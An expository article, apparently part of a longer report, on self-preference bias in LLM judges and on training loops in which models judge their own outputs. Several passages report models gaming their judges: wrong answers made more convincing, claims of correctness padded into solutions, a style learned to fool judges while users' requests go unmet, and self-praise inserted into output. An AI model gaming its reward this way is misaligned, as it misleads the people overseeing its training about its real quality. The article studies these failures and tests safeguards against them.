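A judge's self-preference can vary widely between tasks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 1.5 times as often as other models' on medical conversations, and 20 times as often on programming problems. The second figure exaggerates the difference, because GPT-5 marked 97% of the programming items correctly, and a ratio between two very small error rates can be very large. But the ratio also rose between the same two tasks for OpenAI's open 120B model, from 1.0 to 6.0, and for Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.7 to 1.3, which means Llama was harsh on its own medical answers and lenient on its own code. Eliminating a judge's self-preference on news summaries therefore gives little reason to expect that it will have none on code.

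Self-preference may also depend on the format of the question. After St. Amand and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to recognise its own text, it chose its own answer in pairwise quality comparisons 31 percentage points more often on average. In the AlpacaEval rankings, however, it mostly moved its own answers down. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that a model this small may struggle to carry a pairwise preference over to a ranking. Barzdukas and colleagues trained the same model with DPO, so their correction might also disappear when the model ranks several summaries or scores them one at a time.

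The largest gap in the Llama experiment is that Barzdukas and colleagues report no separate result for the trained judge with authorship labels shown. Llama's self-preference was much stronger with these labels, but the DPO training used only prompts that hid them. Testing the trained judge with labels would only require changing the prompt. Swapping the labels on half of the items, as Chae and colleagues did, would be better still, because it would separate the effect of the label from that of the text.

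A proper test of removal would not need many items. On AlpacaEval, Llama's excess for its own losing answers was 6.8 points. If the difference between a losing answer by the judge and its replacement has a standard deviation of 30 points across items, 144 losing answers would give a standard error of 2.5 points, enough to detect a 6.8-point excess about four times in five. The 283 items that people checked in the Llama experiment probably include about 165 on which Llama's summary lost, so the comparison with GPT-3.5 needs only replacement summaries from other models and panel verdicts on them. A second rival and a second task would each need a similar number of new items. Every item could be used twice, once with authorship hidden and once with it shown.

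## Judges trained on their own preferences

Some developers train a judge on its own verdicts instead of a gold panel's labels. This is cheaper, but the judge's verdicts can't correct its own bias. A panel's labels may be wrong, but they can contradict the judge because they come from outside it.

In the bridge example, the judge picks its own vague summary, so "1" becomes the chosen output and "2" the rejected one. DPO then reinforces the verdict the judge already gave, as it does on every other item. Because the judge's own verdicts serve as the labels, none of them can count as a mistake, so illegitimate self-preference and undeserved self-rejection can't appear in the data. This problem depends on who decides which verdict is right, not on who wrote the text. Con-J's judge learned from its own judgements, but people provided the labels.

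*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) relates self-training to the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a model can't create information it doesn't already contain by training on its own outputs. A judge's label is sampled from its own probabilities, so it adds no evidence about which summary is better. A gold panel's vote can add evidence because it includes the judgments of other models that have read the article.

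Training a judge on its own labels can still remove some inconsistencies. For example, training it on its verdicts averaged over both answer orders could reduce its position bias. But averaging doesn't cancel self-preference, because the judge favours its own answer in both orders.

### How a slight lean becomes near-certainty

The formula for ideal DPO training multiplies the judge's odds by (v / (1 − v))^(1/β), where v is the share of labels that favour a verdict. If the labels are random draws from the judge's own verdicts, v is the judge's own probability p. Then

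odds after one round = ( p / (1 − p) )^(1 + 1/β)

At a beta of 0.1, the exponent is 11. If a judge starts by giving its own answer a 60% probability, its odds are 1.5. Training raises them to 1.5^11, or about 86.5, which is a probability of 98.9%. The same exponent follows from Huang and colleagues' formula for a model whose reward is its own log-probability.

| Starting probability | One round, beta 0.1 | Two rounds, beta 0.1 | One round, beta 0.5 |
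|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 60.8% | 99.2% | 53.0% |
| 55% | 90.1% | over 99.9% | 64.6% |
| 60% | 98.9% | over 99.9% | 77.1% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92.7% |

The second round assumes fresh labels from the trained judge, which also becomes the new reference model. Real training would usually fall short of these figures. To go from 60% to 98.9%, the log-odds must rise by about 4.1, which may be more than a run as short as the one on Llama 3.1 8B can produce. But if each pair records only the judge's more probable verdict, v is 1 and the formula sets no upper limit.

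Under ideal training no verdict flips, because a probability above one half stays above it. The judge is right as often as before, but it assigns much higher probabilities to its wrong verdicts. In the bridge example, it gave the vague summary 80% in one order and 60% in the other, and one ideal round would raise the average from 70% to 99.4%. Suppose that on another item it gives its own losing answer 60% and another model's losing answer 50%. The gap in favor of its own answer would grow from 10 points to 49. A developer who sends close calls to human reviewers would also miss most of them, because their probabilities would no longer be near one half.

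### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The best-known loop of this kind trains a model's answers, and its judging changes as a by-product. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people. They added 1,630 examples of judging, which a version of the model had written and which they kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

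1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It scores every answer out of 5, three times over, and the scores are averaged.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair for DPO, with a beta of 0.1.

The trained model then starts the next round. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each version's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and how often each version's own scores ranked two answers in the same order as people had.

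| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% |
| With judging examples added | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement in judging came from examples filtered using human rankings, which added 13.6 points, compared with 3.0 from two rounds of self-rewarding. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the smaller gain came from the model getting better at following instructions in general.

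The answers improved, and team members who compared 50 of them blind also preferred the later versions. But the average answer more than doubled in length, which tends to raise a judge's score, and there was no gain on tasks such as maths and logical reasoning. The team ran only two rounds of DPO and expected that the effect "likely saturates".

None of this measures self-preference. People wrote all the answers in the judging test, so the model never had to choose between its own answer and another's. It didn't face that choice in the loop either, because it had written all four candidates. It could still have favoured the candidate most typical of its style, and that habit might show up as self-preference in a later comparison with another model.

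### Overconfident labels in small models

Smaller models make more labelling mistakes, and training in a loop can compound them. If two answers are about equally good, the model's ranking of them is nearly random, but DPO treats the winner as certainly better. The next version is then more likely to rank similar answers the same way. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to stop this in *CREAM* by checking whether successive versions of a model agree on rankings.

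They worked with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion weights. Models of this size got worse from the first round when they scored answers in reply to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues ranked five answers to each question by DPO's implicit reward instead. The previous version of the model then ranks the same five answers. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all the questions. The loss becomes

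loss = C × DPO loss + (1 − C) × DPO loss with the labels swapped

If the versions always agree, this is ordinary DPO. If they sometimes disagree, the loss has a minimum, unlike the DPO loss on a single recorded preference. With C at 0.92 and a beta of 0.1, the gradient for a pair reaches zero once its log-odds have risen by about 24.

The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of science, common-sense and maths questions.

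| Rounds of self-training | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

Plain self-rewarding peaked after one round and ended almost 12 points below where it began. CREAM peaked after three rounds and lost only a point afterwards. It also did better than two simpler restraints. After two rounds, a penalty for moving away from the reference model reached 81.8, and averaging three versions' rewards reached 81.3.

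The results for Llama 2 show the limits of the method. Two rounds of plain self-rewarding lowered the model's average score from 49.4 to 40.1. CREAM raised it to 50.5, but an outside reward model with access to the correct answers raised it to 59.4. On Llama 3, CREAM did slightly better than the outside reward model, perhaps because Llama 3's own rankings were more reliable to begin with.

Wang and colleagues give CREAM's first consistency rate as 0.73 in one place and 0.39 in another, which is hard to interpret. At 0.39, the loss would give the swapped labels more weight than the original ones, yet accuracy rose in that round.

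Agreement between versions also isn't evidence that either is right. A model that always favours its own style will agree with its previous version in this preference, so C will be high and the preference will pass into the next round. CREAM filters out rankings that fluctuate, so it helps with noise but doesn't correct a stable self-preference.

### When judging is easier than answering

Self-training can still help if a model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Huang and colleagues point out that a model can easily compute how probable a given answer is, while finding the most probable answer can be intractable. The model may therefore contain knowledge that is missing from its usual answers. In their tests, sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat the model's ordinary output.

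This argument doesn't apply to one-token verdicts. There are only two possible outputs, and the judge computes the probability of both before it replies, so there is nothing to search for. A judge that reasons first, however, can write several judgements of the same item, and their majority may be more reliable than any one of them.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model can gain from training on its own ratings. They had the model write 128 answers to each question, kept those it rated highly, and measured how much more accurate these were than the whole set, a difference they call the generation-verification gap. For small models such as Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every rating method. Larger models had a positive gap in maths, but it fell to about zero within a few rounds of training, and the answers became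 less varied. Most models gained nothing on questions that required recalling facts, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports the most impressive gain. Qwen3-4B-Base solved school maths problems and was then asked, "Is the answer correct?" Its probability of replying "Yes" served as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers. The model probably knew how to solve most of these problems already, and part of the gain may only come from learning to put the final answer where the scoring program looked for it.

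When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with claims that they were correct. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward.

### More convincing mistakes

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied the same kind of failure under DPO. In each round, Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions and judged each answer without seeing the solution. Its verdicts determined which answers were used as chosen outputs and which as rejected outputs. Beta was 0.1, as in the Llama experiment from *Breaking the Mirror*, but the adapter was smaller and the learning rate four times as high. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many mistakes for the judge to catch.

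After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In one run, the share of its wrong answers that it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while the share for correct answers stayed at about 96%. After five rounds, acceptance was still near 90% and accuracy was about the same.

Zhou also showed the new wrong answers to the original, untrained judge. It too accepted more of them (89%, up from 65%), so the answers had become more convincing. When Zhou repeated the training with labels from the answer key, acceptance of wrong answers stayed level and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the problem came from the self-made labels, not from DPO.

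The damage depends on how often the model is wrong:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

This gap has the same form as Roytburg and colleagues' bias score: unearned credit minus unrecognised merit. It can't exceed 1 − accuracy. When the model could reason first and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only 9 points. The outcome also varies by chance. With Gemma 3 12B in both roles, the acceptance rate rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

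Zhou measured whether a model accepts its own wrong answers, not whether it prefers them to a rival's better ones. Much of the increase in acceptance wasn't favouritism, because judges from other families also accepted more of the trained model's mistakes (Gemma 3 12B went from 76% to 92%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 48% to 57%). No known experiment trains a judge on its own pairwise verdicts for several rounds and tracks its illegitimate self-preference against outside labels. Such an experiment would only need to re-judge the evaluator-quality baseline's replacement answers after every round.

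### What trained judges do to the models they reward

Outside labels don't remove the danger if the trained judge is then used to reward another model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge to score answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. They then used the small judges to reward three other models during reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold judge.

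Some of the small judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. The table shows their agreement with the gold judge (1 is perfect) alongside what happened to the models they rewarded.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's score for the rewarded models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
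| 4B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning without such examples | 0.85 | Rose, then fell |

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set was a poor guide to which judge would stay reliable when models were trained against it. The 14B judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the successful 4B judge did, yet models learned to get almost the maximum score from it while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a penalty for diverging from the reference model didn't prevent it.

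Even the rising scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the successful 4B judge and found that the model had stopped doing what users asked. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, it used a style of writing it had learned that fools judges. The gold judge was still fooled after they rewrote its instructions to warn against this style. GPT-4.1 was fooled too, and preferred the model's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

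This problem is more serious than preference leakage because the answers here were worthless. It also shows the risk of using the same gold judge or panel to label the training data and score the outcome. Llama after DPO on gold labels most resembles the judges that didn't reason, since it replies with a single token. Its improved agreement with a panel would be weak evidence of how safely it could reward another model.

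### Safeguards for self-judging

Zhou tested several ways of catching the convincing mistakes. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each one let through after training.

| Safeguard | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| A larger judge from the same family (14B) | 77% |
| An instruction to recompute the answer | 72% |
| Three judges from different families, all of which must accept | 55% |
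| The judge writes its own answer before comparing | 1.2% |
| The judge solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

The three-judge figure comes from the best of three runs, and the average across all three was 65%. Zhou attributes the failure to the judges all responding to how plausible an answer looks. When the panel supplied the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards of four models, and accuracy still collapsed. A gold panel that labels a fixed set of summaries in advance is safer, because no model is learning to write summaries that the panel will accept.

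Panels work better when their members answer the question themselves instead of approving someone else's answer. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied models that reward themselves for giving their own most common answer. Suppose 70% of a model's attempts give the same wrong answer, 20% give the right one and 10% give another wrong one. Rewarding the majority answer gives the wrong reward to 90% of the attempts. Rewarding each answer by its share of the attempts lowers the average error only from 0.90 to 0.66. Tan and colleagues pooled the attempts of several models and adjusted the rewards for how much the models agreed. This method performed 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method and 3.6% worse than training on true answers.

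Having the judge answer first was by far the most effective safeguard in Zhou's tests, but the judge must be able to solve the problem. Qwen3 4B could solve about 93% of the maths questions when allowed to reason. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose among 16 candidate programs and compared how often they approved the chosen program with how often that program passed the tests. Answering first cut the gap from 38 percentage points to 23 for an 8B judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

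The method also needs answers that either match or don't. If a judge wrote its own summary of the bridge story and then rewarded summaries for resembling it, the judge would be using self-preference as its grading standard. Zhou suggests committing to a rubric instead. For a news summary, the judge could list the facts that matter before it sees either candidate, although the list would still reflect its own taste.

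A small number of outside labels can keep a judge's accuracy from collapsing. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answer on 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable through the long run that had otherwise ended in collapse. With 1%, it declined only slightly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar remedy for a model that had learned to insert praise of its own output. Part of the model's reward came from a rule-based check of correctness, which praise could not influence.

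Those labels all had definite right answers. A few human opinions about summaries would be less reliable training data, and they are also easy to overfit. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge whose instructions were tuned on 15 software projects agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those projects, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. If the 15 belong to that set and every project counts equally, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. A developer who collects 50 human labels for disputed summaries should therefore keep some out of training and use them only to test the judge.
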